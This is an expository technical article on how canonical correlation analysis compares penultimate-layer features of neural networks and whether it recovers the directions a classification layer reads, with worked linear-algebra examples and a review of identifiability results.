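# Using canonical correlation analysis to find the directions a neural network uses for classification

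## Which directions does a classification layer read, and what does CCA compute?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for comparing two sets of variables that describe the same items. It finds a weighted sum of the variables in each set so that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible, then finds a second such pair, and so on until there are as many pairs as variables in the smaller set. Researchers use it to compare the internal activations of two neural networks.

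In *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features*, Moreau, Vassilev and Chen (2021) used CCA more narrowly, applying it to the activations just before the last layer in pairs of networks that had separately learned the same classification task. They reported that the most strongly correlated weighted sums of activations nearly coincide with the ones from which the last layer computes its class scores. If this holds in general, CCA can locate the small part of a network's internal state on which its answer depends, using only a second network for comparison. Judging the claim takes some linear algebra, first about the last layer and then about CCA.

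### The last layer of a classifier

A neural classifier has two parts. The first and much larger part is a feature extractor, which turns an input, such as an image or a minute of accelerometer readings, into a list of d numbers. These are the penultimate features, written h: the activations that enter the network's last layer. That last layer, the classification layer, is linear. It multiplies h by a weight matrix W, which has one row per class, and adds a constant for each class:

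z = Wh + b

The K entries of z are the logits, one score for each of the K classes. Row i of W is the class weight vector wᵢ, so the logit of class i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Features usually outnumber classes. One of the networks that Moreau and colleagues studied, a ResNet image classifier, has 64 penultimate features for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-50, a larger network in the same family, with 2,048 features for 1,000 classes. Because the layer maps 2,048 numbers linearly to 1,000, the features can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. These directions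 span the null space of W.

The softmax loses one direction more. Add the same number t to every logit, and every exponential in the formula grows by the same factor exp(t), which cancels between numerator and denominator. No other change to the logits leaves the probabilities alone, as a proof in *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) establishes. The quickest way to see this is to divide one probability by another and take the logarithm:

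log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The probabilities therefore determine every difference between logits, but not a constant added to all of them. The right-hand side also shows that the features affect the prediction only through the differences between class weight vectors. The span of those differences is the read subspace.

The differences between class weight vectors span at most K−1 dimensions. With the first class as a reference, all of them can be built from the K−1 differences w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁ and so on. For example, w₃ − w₂ = (w₃ − w₁) − (w₂ − w₁). The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) reaches the same count from the parameters. Subtracting the same vector from all K class weight vectors changes no probability, so one of them can be set to zero, which leaves K−1 free. For ResNet-50 this gives at most 999 directions out of 2,048, and for the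 CIFAR-10 network at most nine out of 64. Moreau and colleagues compare K canonical directions with the K class weight vectors, which is the right count for the logits but one too many for the probabilities.

A toy classifier shows both kinds of loss. Let it have three features, two classes, no bias, and the class weight vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The logits are

z₁ = 2h₁ + h₃ and z₂ = h₃

For the features (1, 5, 3), the logits are 5 and 3, and the first class gets a probability of 0.88. Changing the features to (1, −40, 100) raises the logits to 102 and 100 but leaves the probability at 0.88. Changing only the first feature, from 1 to −1, lowers the probability to 0.12. The second feature doesn't affect either logit, and the third adds the same amount to both, so it cancels in the softmax. Only the difference of the two class weight vectors, (2, 0, 0), affects the probabilities, so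 the read subspace is a single line, as expected from K−1 = 1. Neither class weight vector lies on that line.

Trained networks also have a direction like the third feature. Zöngür and colleagues factorised the weight matrices of many image classifiers. They found that the weakest direction that still affects the logits aligns almost perfectly with the one that moves all logits together. They suspect that training produces this alignment, because moving all logits together does not change the loss.

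Features vary considerably along the directions the layer does not read (its null space), so one cannot find the read subspace just by looking for variation. Zöngür and colleagues observed strong variation in the null space. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) measured it in networks trained on versions of the CIFAR data in which some classes have very few examples, and found that the rare classes often scatter more widely there than the common ones. Such variation can be useful for spotting inputs unlike the training data. *ViM* (2022) describes an earlier method for this task, NuSA, which bases its score on the part of the features that lies in the null space and so does not affect the predicted class.

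### Where CCA came from

The read subspace can be computed directly from the weight matrix, by subtraction. CCA uses only recorded activations, not weights. Hotelling (1936) introduced it in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* and coined the terms canonical variate and canonical correlation. One of his examples compared schoolchildren's reading speed and reading power with their speed and power in arithmetic, to find out what the two abilities have in common (Karakasis and Saad, 2026, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*). Deep CCA, from 2013, replaces each weighted sum in CCA with a neural network. CCA has been used to study networks themselves since 2017. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wrote in *SVCCA* that nobody had yet compared deep representations this way, though others had used CCA to compare modelled with measured brain activity and to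 train multilingual word embeddings. Their variant first reduces each set of activations to its high-variance directions. *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) uses the directions that CCA finds to transform a network's features, while most earlier work used them only to measure similarity.

### How the computation goes

CCA needs two sets of measurements on the same N inputs. The first set is the penultimate features h of the network under study. The second set, called the second view, is a list of variables g. In the experiments of Moreau and colleagues, g holds the penultimate features of another network, but it could also hold labels or logits. The two sets may have different numbers of variables, but matching rows must come from the same input. For example, if row 17 of the first table comes from a certain minute of accelerometer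 data, row 17 of the second must come from the same minute, even if a magnetometer recorded it.

The aim is to choose weights a for the features and weights c for the second view so that the sums a·h and c·g correlate as strongly as possible. Write C₁ for the covariance matrix of the features, C₂ for that of the second view, and C₁₂ for the table of covariances between the two. The quantity to maximise is then

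corr(a·h, c·g) = aᵀC₁₂c / √(aᵀC₁a · cᵀC₂c)

The numerator is the covariance of the two sums. The denominator divides out their standard deviations, so lengthening a or c gains nothing. Hotelling solved the problem with Lagrange multipliers. Karakasis and Saad recommend a route with four steps, which gives the same answer:

1. Centre both sets: subtract from every variable its mean over the N inputs. The bias b drops out of the problem here, as Moreau and colleagues point out, because it adds the same constant to a logit for every input.
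2. Whiten each set. Multiply the centred features by S₁ = C₁^(−1/2), the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, and the second view by S₂ = C₂^(−1/2). Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every variable has variance one and no two variables in the set correlate.
3. Form the cross-covariance matrix of the whitened sets, M = S₁C₁₂S₂, and take its singular value decomposition, M = URVᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and R is a diagonal matrix whose entries ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values.
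4. Return to the original coordinates: aᵢ = S₁uᵢ and cᵢ = S₂vᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th columns of U and V.

The vectors aᵢ and cᵢ are the canonical vectors. Each is a list of weights, one per variable, so aᵢ is the same kind of object as a class weight vector. The values that aᵢ·h and cᵢ·g take over the data are the canonical variates. The canonical correlation of the i-th pair is ρᵢ, which lies between zero and one.

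Whitening the variables first allows the singular value decomposition to find the sums with the highest correlation. In whitened coordinates, any weight vector of length one produces a sum with variance one, so the denominator of the correlation is one and the correlation equals uᵀMv. By a standard theorem, the largest value of uᵀMv over unit vectors u and v is the top singular value of M. The next pair maximises the same quantity among sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on, until there are as many pairs as the smaller set has variables. Each canonical variate correlates with its own partner and with no other variate in either set.

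Step 2 fails if the features are redundant, for instance if one neuron is constant over the data or duplicates another, because C₁ then has no inverse. Moreau and colleagues deal with this by first dropping directions that together hold 0.01% of the variance. Equal canonical correlations also cause a problem. When two are equal, the data determine only the plane that the two canonical vectors span, and any rotation within that plane (the same in both whitened sets) is an equally good solution. When two are nearly equal, the individual vectors are unstable. Testing whether the top canonical vectors span the read subspace is therefore safer than testing whether the third canonical vector equals a particular class weight vector.

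Suppose the toy classifier's three features are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 100 and 4. A second network has two features. The first is g₁ = 4h₁ + e, where e is independent noise with variance 9, so g₁ has variance 16 + 9 = 25. The second is noise independent of everything else. The only nonzero covariance between the two networks' features is between h₁ and g₁, and it equals 4. Whitening divides h₁ by its standard deviation of 1 and g₁ by its standard deviation of 5, so the matrix M has a single nonzero entry, 4/5. The first canonical correlation is therefore 0.8 and the second is zero. The first canonical vector for the toy classifier's features is (1, 0, 0), which has the same direction as (2, 0, 0), the vector that the classification layer reads.

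That match was built into the example, which made the second network follow the first feature. If it had followed the second feature, CCA would have ranked that feature first, and the classifier, which does not depend on it, would have been the same. The four steps do not use the classes or W, so any link between the top canonical vectors and the read subspace must come from what the two networks share.

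### Invariance to linear maps

Hotelling wanted to describe the relation between two sets of variables in a way that did not depend on how the variables in each set were expressed. For example, we could record a person's shoulder height and the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head, or shoulder height and full stature. The second pair is a linear recombination of the first, so both should have the same relation to any other set of measurements. Canonical correlations have this property for every invertible linear map. If we replace the features h by h′ = Ah, with A invertible, any weighted sum a·h equals a′·h′ for the weights a′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀa. Both versions of the features therefore give the same set of weighted sums, so the highest attainable correlation is the same.

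Class weight vectors transform in the same way. For the network to produce the same logits from h′ as from h, each wᵢ has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀwᵢ. If a canonical vector lies in the read subspace before the change of coordinates, it still does afterwards. So the answer to Moreau and colleagues' question does not depend on the basis.

This invariance matters for neural networks because the neurons of a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so neuron 17 in one training run need not correspond to neuron 17 in a run from a different random start. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give this missing alignment as a main reason for using CCA. More generally, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity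 of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that one can transform a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights without altering the output. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, works with two such changes, reordering neurons and rescaling them individually, and neither changes the result of plain CCA. If a method first trims low-variance directions, as SVCCA does, the invariance holds only if the trimming keeps the same subspace, and even the very light trim of Moreau and colleagues makes it approximate.

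Conversely, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two networks with the same number of features and no bias give identical scores on every input, an invertible linear map takes the final features of one to those of the other. With a bias, the map may also include a shift. The theorem assumes that the rank of the readout matrix equals the number of features, which requires at least as many outputs as features. Under that condition, CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps seems exactly right. Language models can meet the condition because their vocabularies are large, but a CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 features and ten classes cannot. Two such classifiers can agree on every logit and still have features that no linear map connects, because their features can vary differently along the directions that their last layers do not read.

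### How CCA differs from PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a more familiar way to rank directions, and it uses only one set of variables. It finds the unit vector along which the data have the largest variance, then the perpendicular one with the largest remaining variance, and so on. These vectors are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. In the toy example, PCA ranks the second feature first because its variance is 100, and ranks the first feature last even though it is the only one that affects the prediction. PCA's ranking also depends on the features' units. If we multiply the first feature by 20 and divide the matching class weights by 20, the classifier's output stays the same for every input, but the feature's variance becomes 400 and PCA ranks it first. The canonical correlation is 0.8 before and after this rescaling.

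CCA ignores how much variance a direction has because it first whitens the data, which gives every direction a variance of one. This helps when the shared signal is weak. Karakasis and Saad describe two mobile-phone base stations that both receive a faint transmission from a user on the boundary between their cells, beneath much stronger transmissions from users close to one station or the other. Ranking signals by energy discards the faint signal that both stations receive, but CCA can recover it. However, Kornblith and colleagues argue that how much variance a direction has carries information, because networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, which plain CCA treats the same as small ones.

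## Why would the directions two networks share be the ones the classifier reads?

Moreau and colleagues argue that the top canonical vectors match the read subspace because the two networks have similar logits. They first consider two networks with identical logits on every input. Each logit is a weighted sum of penultimate features, so a weighted sum of one network's features correlates perfectly with a weighted sum of the other's. CCA ranks pairs by correlation, so it returns these sums before any that correlate less. Real networks never agree this closely, but if both classify well, their logits both follow the true class and should correlate. Moreau and colleagues therefore expect CCA to find the class directions first here too.

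They used the argument to simplify a method for combining sensors. Two earlier groups had trained one network per sensor, applied CCA to the penultimate features, added up the matched canonical variates and trained a classifier on the sums. If the top variates carry the same information as the logits, adding the variates is roughly the same as adding the two networks' logits class by class, which doesn't require CCA. One of the groups had also got similar results by averaging the networks' output probabilities.

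### Two conditions

Moreau and colleagues state two conditions for the argument. First, the features must come from the layer just before the logits, because a logit is a weighted sum of features only at that layer. Logits depend nonlinearly on the activations of earlier layers, so an earlier layer may have no direction that corresponds to a class. Second, the logits must correlate between the networks more strongly than anything else in the features.

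Moreau and colleagues think that real networks meet the condition on the logits. They cite Mania and colleagues, who found that networks trained on the same problem make much more similar predictions than their accuracies would suggest. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right on 81% of inputs, but real pairs are both right more often.

This is good evidence that logits correlate, but CCA finds them first only if they correlate more strongly than anything else the networks share. Suppose that in each network the logit difference between two classes correlates at 0.9 with the true class. If the errors are independent, the two logit differences correlate at 0.81 with each other, and shared errors would raise this correlation. A direction unrelated to the class would still come first if it correlated at 0.95 between the networks.

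The condition also has to hold for every direction that the classifier reads. With K classes there can be K−1 of them, and the top K−1 canonical vectors can span the subspace they form only if its most weakly correlated direction is still more correlated between the networks than every direction outside it. This is harder when the networks use different sensors. Moreau and colleagues trained networks on the SHL 2018 dataset of smartphone recordings, labelled with eight ways of travelling. They expected the accelerometer and gyrometer to be most useful for recognising walking, running and cycling, and the magnetometer, which reacts to ferromagnetic objects and electric motors, to be best for recognising trains and subways. If a magnetometer network can barely distinguish walking from cycling, its logits for those two classes have little in common with those of an accelerometer network. Moreau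 and colleagues did find a weaker match between networks using different sensors than between networks using the same one.

### An example with more noise than signal

A small example shows how CCA can find the class even when noise dominates the features. Let s be the class signal, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classes are equally common, so s has variance 1. The first network has features (s + n, n) and the second has (s + 2m, m), where n and m are independent, normally distributed noises with variance 9. The networks share only s. The feature s + n has variance 10, and s + 2m has variance 37. These two features are the only ones that correlate across the networks, and their correlation is only 1/√(10 × 37), or about 0.05.

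CCA solves this by subtracting the noise. With weights (1, −1) for the first network and (1, −2) for the second, the sums are

(s + n) − n = s and (s + 2m) − 2m = s

so the first canonical correlation is 1. The second is zero, because the networks share nothing else. PCA on the first network's features gives a very different result. Its top direction is close to (1, 1) and holds 97% of the variance, but only about 3% of the variance along that direction comes from the class.

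A well-trained classifier would also use the weights (1, −1). If it read only the first feature, it would be right 63% of the time, because that feature is a signal of ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the second feature removes the noise and makes every prediction correct. Noise that belongs to only one network lowers that network's accuracy and its correlation with the other network, so training and CCA both lead to weights that cancel the noise. The weights may not match if training went badly, because a poor classifier might read only the first feature while CCA would still return (1, −1).

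The example can also help explain how networks with such similar features can perform so differently, a question Moreau and colleagues leave open at the end of their paper. Their accelerometer, gyrometer and magnetometer networks had average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 90%, 80% and 67%.

One possible answer is that some noise cannot be cancelled. If we add independent normal noise with variance 0.25 to the first feature of the first network and variance 4 to the first feature of the second, CCA still chooses (1, −1) and (1, −2), which are also the best weights for classification. But the canonical correlation falls to 0.4, and the networks classify 98% and 69% of inputs correctly. CCA can therefore find the best direction for classification in both networks even if one classifies much less accurately.

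### When the networks share more than the class

Now suppose the inputs are images and each network has a third feature that records the image's brightness with a little noise. The two brightness features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the class. The class signal still has a correlation of 0.4 between the networks, so CCA ranks brightness first. With two classes, the classifier reads a single direction, so we would keep only the first canonical direction, which is brightness, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Keeping two directions would recover the class signal, but we couldn't tell from the canonical correlations which of the two it was. If neither signal had any noise, both correlations would be 1, and CCA could return any mixture of the two.

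Karakasis and Saad show that, without noise, CCA returns exactly what can be computed as a weighted sum from either set of features. It therefore isolates the factor of interest only if the two sets have nothing else in common. In one of their examples, sensors track a speaker's tongue, lips and jaw while a microphone records the sound. Both recordings depend on the phoneme (the speech sound), but also on who is speaking, how fast, and the speaker's age and sex. When classifying phonemes, these other shared factors are nuisances.

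Replacing the weighted sums with nonlinear functions does not solve the problem. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026) prove in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors* that nonlinear CCA can recover shared factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Such a map can mix the class with the brightness.

In *Deep Multi-View Learning via Task-Optimal CCA* (2019), Couture, Kwitt and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into left and right halves. Without using labels, they trained a pair of networks, one per half, to produce 50 outputs that correlated as strongly as possible. They then fitted a linear classifier to the outputs for one half and tested it on those for the other. With SoftCCA, one of the training methods, accuracy at first rose with total correlation, but among the settings with the highest total correlation, it ranged from 20%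 to 80%. Further experiments indicated that some of the correlated directions did not help to tell the digits apart. This is plausible because the two halves of a digit also share its slant and stroke thickness.

Couture and colleagues found that adding a classification loss to the training objective helped a great deal. On speech recordings much like those that Karakasis and Saad describe, deep CCA reached 62% accuracy on 38 phonetic labels, and the best version of Couture and colleagues' method reached 79.5%. They had normalised each speaker's recordings beforehand, which removes some of the information about the speaker that both recordings contain.

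The networks of Moreau and colleagues had already learned to classify before CCA was applied, so shared nuisances should be less of a problem for them. Long training can also cause neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge to their mean. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) studies this effect in language models. Neural collapse would leave less variation due to brightness, but the classification loss does not penalise variation along directions that the last layer ignores, so two networks trained on the same images could both retain a nuisance there. Using different sensors helps because anything that only one sensor picks up cannot correlate with the other network's features, but the class signal may correlate less as well.

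### What identical outputs imply

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a rigorous version of the equal-logits argument. They assume only that two networks give equal probabilities for every input. Since the probabilities determine every difference between logits, these differences must be equal too. Now take one class as the reference and stack the K−1 differences between its weight vector and the others as the rows of a matrix D. Write D′ and h′ for the second network's matrix and features. Once the features are centred, the biases drop out and

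Dh = D′h′

Each row of this equation is a weighted sum of one network's features that equals a weighted sum of the other's.

If D has fewer rows than the network has features, the equation determines only part of the feature space. The SHL networks of Moreau and colleagues have 128 features and eight classes, so D has seven rows. If two such networks had identical outputs, at most seven independent weighted sums of features would have to agree. CCA would find a canonical correlation of 1 for each direction in the subspace the classifier reads. If nothing else correlated perfectly, those canonical vectors would span exactly that subspace. Marconato and colleagues have since extended the theory to agreement on a linear subspace, as Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. The extension also covers networks with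 different numbers of features.

If there are at least as many rows as features, the whole feature space can be determined. Let d be the number of features, and choose d pairs of classes. Use the differences between their weight vectors as the columns of a square matrix L, and do the same for the second network to get L′. Then Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′, and if both matrices are invertible,

h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′

so an invertible linear map takes one network's features to the other's. Roeder and colleagues call the existence of such pairs the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 classes. They consider it a mild assumption when there are enough classes, because randomly initialised weight vectors are almost never linearly dependent. The theorem of Lee and Kondor described earlier reaches a similar conclusion from identical scores.

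When the diversity condition holds, the classifier reads the whole feature space and every canonical correlation is 1, so CCA does not rank any direction above another. Moreau and colleagues describe this theorem as the closest work to their own, and their conclusion credits it with showing that CCA finds the classification directions. But their networks have far more features than classes, so they cannot satisfy the diversity condition, and networks that do satisfy it have no smaller subspace for CCA to find. The part of the proof that supports their claim is the equation Dh = D′h′, which does not require diversity.

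### Networks with more classes than features

Roeder and colleagues first tested their theorem in a simulation that met all its conditions. They drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and divided them by angle into 18 classes. They trained a network on these classes and used its predictions as the true labels, so a network of the same design could represent the labels exactly. They then trained two more networks of that design from different random starts. Each had only two penultimate features, far fewer than the 17 independent weight differences that 18 classes allow. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. By then, a linear map aligned the two sets of features almost perfectly.

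They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top and bottom parts of an image, a task without class labels but with the same mathematical form. The features of separately trained networks became more linearly similar with more training, more data and wider layers.

Language models are the most important classifiers with more classes than features. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so every token in the vocabulary is a class. Wu and Papyan give vocabulary sizes of around 50,000 for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1. GPT-2 has only 768 to 1,600 penultimate features, depending on the version.

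Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They used SVCCA to compare the models at the last hidden layer and at three earlier ones, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components. Averaged over all pairs of models, the correlations were much higher in the last layer than in the earlier ones. This fits the theory, but the theorem does not strictly apply to these models because they have different numbers of features and do not make identical predictions.

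In a closer test, Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They looked for the linear map that best took one copy's features to the other's and measured the remaining error as a fraction of the diameter of the feature space. The error was 0.131, compared with 0.150 for a rigid map, which can rotate, reflect and rescale the features but not stretch them unevenly, and 0.219 for a map that can only reorder them. For a pair of ResNet-18 networks, the linear error was 0.175.

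Nelson and colleagues call the alignment of the language models excellent, but a linear map aligned masked autoencoders even better, with errors of 0.036 and 0.048. Masked autoencoders learn to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not cover them. The Pythia result therefore supports approximate agreement, but not the exact linear relation that the theorem gives for identical outputs.

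Other language models seem to share linear structure too. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports linear CKA scores between 0.595 and 0.881 for comparisons between commercial models that turn text into vectors. Linear CKA is a similarity index that runs from zero to one. The paper adds that the theorem is guaranteed only if the architectures, training objectives and data match. But the proof requires equal probabilities and the same number of features, which two networks can have even if their architectures are quite different. Matching the training makes equal probabilities more likely, but the proof doesn't require it.

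Nelson and colleagues also extend the theory to earlier layers. If two networks have the same outputs, their earlier features agree up to a rigid map and an error. The error is small if the later layers roughly preserve distances between nearby points. This result does not help find a small read subspace in an earlier layer, because later layers that ignore the directions outside that subspace do not preserve distances along them.

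### When outputs are only nearly identical

Separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether nearly equal probabilities are enough for the networks' features to be linearly related. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input, this is the average over classes of the logarithm of the first network's probability divided by the second's, weighted by the first network's probabilities. The result is then averaged over inputs. They proved that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the two networks' features.

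The proof rearranges clusters of features. In a version with five equally common classes and two features, the first network's class weight vectors each have length 20 and are evenly spaced around a circle in the order A, B, C, D, E. Every input's feature vector has length 1 and points along the weight vector of its own class. An input of class A then has a logit of 20 for A, 6.2 for the neighbours B and E, and −16.2 for C and D. The second network is the same except that the order is A, C, E, B, D. The features move with their classes, so an input of class A still has a logit of 20 for A, but it now has 6.2 for its new neighbours C and D, and −16.2 for B and E.

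Both networks give the correct class a probability of about 0.999998, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.00004. The logits of the wrong classes differ by more than 22, but this barely affects the KL divergence because the softmax turns them all into probabilities very close to zero. Every canonical correlation between the two networks' features is exactly zero, so the features have no linear relation.

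When Nielsen and colleagues simulated their construction, increasing the length of the weight vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. They also proved that two networks can both come arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and still have features far from linearly related.

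Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with two penultimate features so that they could plot the clusters. The truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

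However, the KL divergence between these networks was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, almost as large as the test loss. The experiment shows that networks that perform equally well can arrange their classes differently, but it does not show this for networks whose probabilities nearly match. Such rearrangement also seems more likely in some networks than in others. In further experiments with artificial data and two features, wider networks learned more similar probabilities and more similar features.

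A follow-up paper identifies a better measure of closeness. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits directly, after subtracting each input's mean logit. Let Δ² be the average squared distance between the two networks' logits. For networks with more classes than features, they prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − Δ²/(dμ)

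where d is the number of features and μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits. In other words, μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they can vary. If the logits are close compared with this variance, the features must be close to linearly related. In the five-class example, Δ² is 2,000, d is 2 and μ is 500, so the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

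A small KL divergence limits the logit distance if no probability falls below some value τ, but only very weakly. The bound that Nielsen and colleagues prove multiplies the KL divergence by 4(log τ)²/τ, which is about 760 million when τ is one in a million.

Nielsen and colleagues also found this difference in practice when they trained student networks to imitate a teacher network, using either the KL divergence or the logit distance as the loss. On an artificial task with seven classes and two features, both kinds of student matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%. But their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.580 when trained on KL divergence and 0.999 when trained on logit distance. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and 50 features, the correlations were 0.515 and about 0.76, although the accuracies were 48% and 49%.

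These results weaken the inference from similar predictions to nearly equal logits. Moreau and colleagues cite agreement on the class with the highest score, which is little evidence that the logits of unlikely classes also agree. Two networks could give almost the same probabilities and still differ greatly in the logits that CCA is supposed to match.

Rearranged clusters are less of a problem for Moreau and colleagues' own networks, because these have more features than classes. A linear map cannot put five clusters around a circle in a new order, because it either preserves or reverses the order of directions around the circle. But if the centres of ten clusters span nine dimensions, as they can in a CIFAR-10 network with 64 features, a linear map and a shift can rearrange them in any way. If the features of each class also lay close to their centre in both networks, CCA would find nine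 canonical correlations close to 1 because the networks share the class labels, even if their logits for the wrong classes were quite different.

This reasoning does not extend to features that vary a lot within each class. Nielsen and colleagues separately construct networks with exactly one more class than features, where the KL divergence is again tiny and no linear map relates the features. A CIFAR-10 network fits this case if we consider only its read subspace, which can have nine dimensions for the ten classes.

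## What does CCA find when the second view is the labels, the logits or the input?

The second view can come from another network, but anyone with a trained classifier can also use its inputs, its logits and, usually, the correct labels for the training data. The steps of CCA are the same for each, but the directions it finds have different meanings.

### Labels

To use labels as the second view, we write each label as a one-hot vector of K numbers, with a one in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. A weighted sum of these numbers equals the correct class's weight, so the weights act as class scores. CCA therefore finds the weighted sum of features and the set of class scores that correlate most strongly.

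For any feature weights a, the best score for a class is the average of a·h over its members. The squared correlation is then the share of the variance of a·h that lies between classes:

ρ² = B / (B + W)

Here B is the variance of the class averages and W is the average variance within a class (in this formula, W is a number and not the weight matrix). Dividing top and bottom by W, and writing λ for the ratio B/W, gives

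ρ² = λ / (1 + λ)

A larger λ always means a larger ρ, so the weights that maximise one also maximise the other. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), Fisher's method for separating known groups, maximises λ, so CCA with one-hot labels is LDA. *Optimized Feature Space Learning for Generating Efficient Binary Codes for Image Retrieval* (2020) credits Maurice Bartlett with first proving this, in 1938. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015) uses the equivalence to build decision trees that split the data along canonical directions.

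The K entries of a one-hot vector always add up to one, so the last entry follows from the others. CCA with labels can therefore find at most K−1 directions with a correlation above zero, and K−1 is also the largest possible dimension of the read subspace. For the same reason, the covariance matrix of the labels has no inverse. To get around this, one can leave out the column for one class or add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. *Canonical Correlation Analysis (CCA) Based Multi-View Classification* (Guo and Wu, 2019) describes adding the constant when data have more variables than examples.

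Because ρ cannot exceed 1, it barely changes as well-separated classes move further apart. Raising λ from 9 to 99 raises ρ only from 0.95 to 0.995. This limit can be useful in training. According to *Optimized Feature Space Learning*, a network trained to maximise λ itself tends to make it very large along one direction and leave it near zero along the others. With a loss based on ρ², separating the same classes further barely reduces the loss, so the network has to improve the remaining directions.

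### Reading weights and patterns

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two features, h₁ and h₂. The average of h₁ differs by 1 between the classes, and the average of h₂ is the same in both. Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. So h₂ alone doesn't help tell the classes apart, but it shares much of its noise with h₁.

LDA multiplies the difference between the class averages, (1, 0), by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. The result is proportional to (1, −0.8), so the canonical variate is h₁ − 0.8h₂. Its class averages are still 1 apart, or 0.5 on either side of the overall mean, which gives B = 0.25. Its variance within a class is

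W = 1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

Then λ is about 0.69 and ρ is about 0.64. For h₁ alone, W is 1, λ is 0.25 and ρ is 0.45. If the features are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the class averages classifies 80% of examples correctly when applied to the canonical variate and 69% when applied to h₁.

The average of h₂ is the same in both classes. Its weight of −0.8 subtracts noise from h₁, as in the earlier example with noisy features. To see how a signal shows up in the features, we need its pattern, which is the covariance of each feature with the canonical variate, divided by the variance of the variate. The total variance of h₁ is 1.25, so its covariance with h₁ − 0.8h₂ is 1.25 − 0.64 = 0.61. For h₂, the covariance is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The variance of the variate is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, so the pattern is (1, 0), which equals the difference between the class averages.

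Neuroscientists often have to make this distinction, because brain sensors pick up a lot of shared noise. They call the conversion from weights to patterns the Haufe transformation, after a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, where a decoder may give weight to a source with no relevant signal to cancel noise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an extreme example in which one brain connection equals the behaviour minus some noise, and another consists only of that noise. Adding the two predicts the behaviour perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, although the noise connection has nothing to do with the behaviour.

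The distinction between weights and patterns also applies to CCA. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, which covers software for controlling computers with brain signals, treats the canonical vectors as filters, or weights, and computes the patterns by inverting the matrix that contains them. Weights and patterns are identical in whitened coordinates, so they differ only after converting back to the original features.

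Class weight vectors are weights for reading a signal, so they should be compared with the canonical vectors. The patterns are the right choice for other purposes, such as changing one example's features to resemble those of another class. In the example above, that means raising h₁ and leaving h₂ unchanged. Moving along the weights (1, −0.8) would also lower h₂, but h₂ does not fall when the class changes.

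### What a layer could read

The directions that CCA finds with labels can coincide with the read subspace. Suppose the features of each class are normally distributed around a class mean μᵢ, with the same covariance matrix S in every class. The best possible classification layer then satisfies

wᵢ − wⱼ = S⁻¹(μᵢ − μⱼ)

for every pair of classes. The right-hand sides span the LDA directions and the left-hand sides span the read subspace, so the two subspaces are equal.

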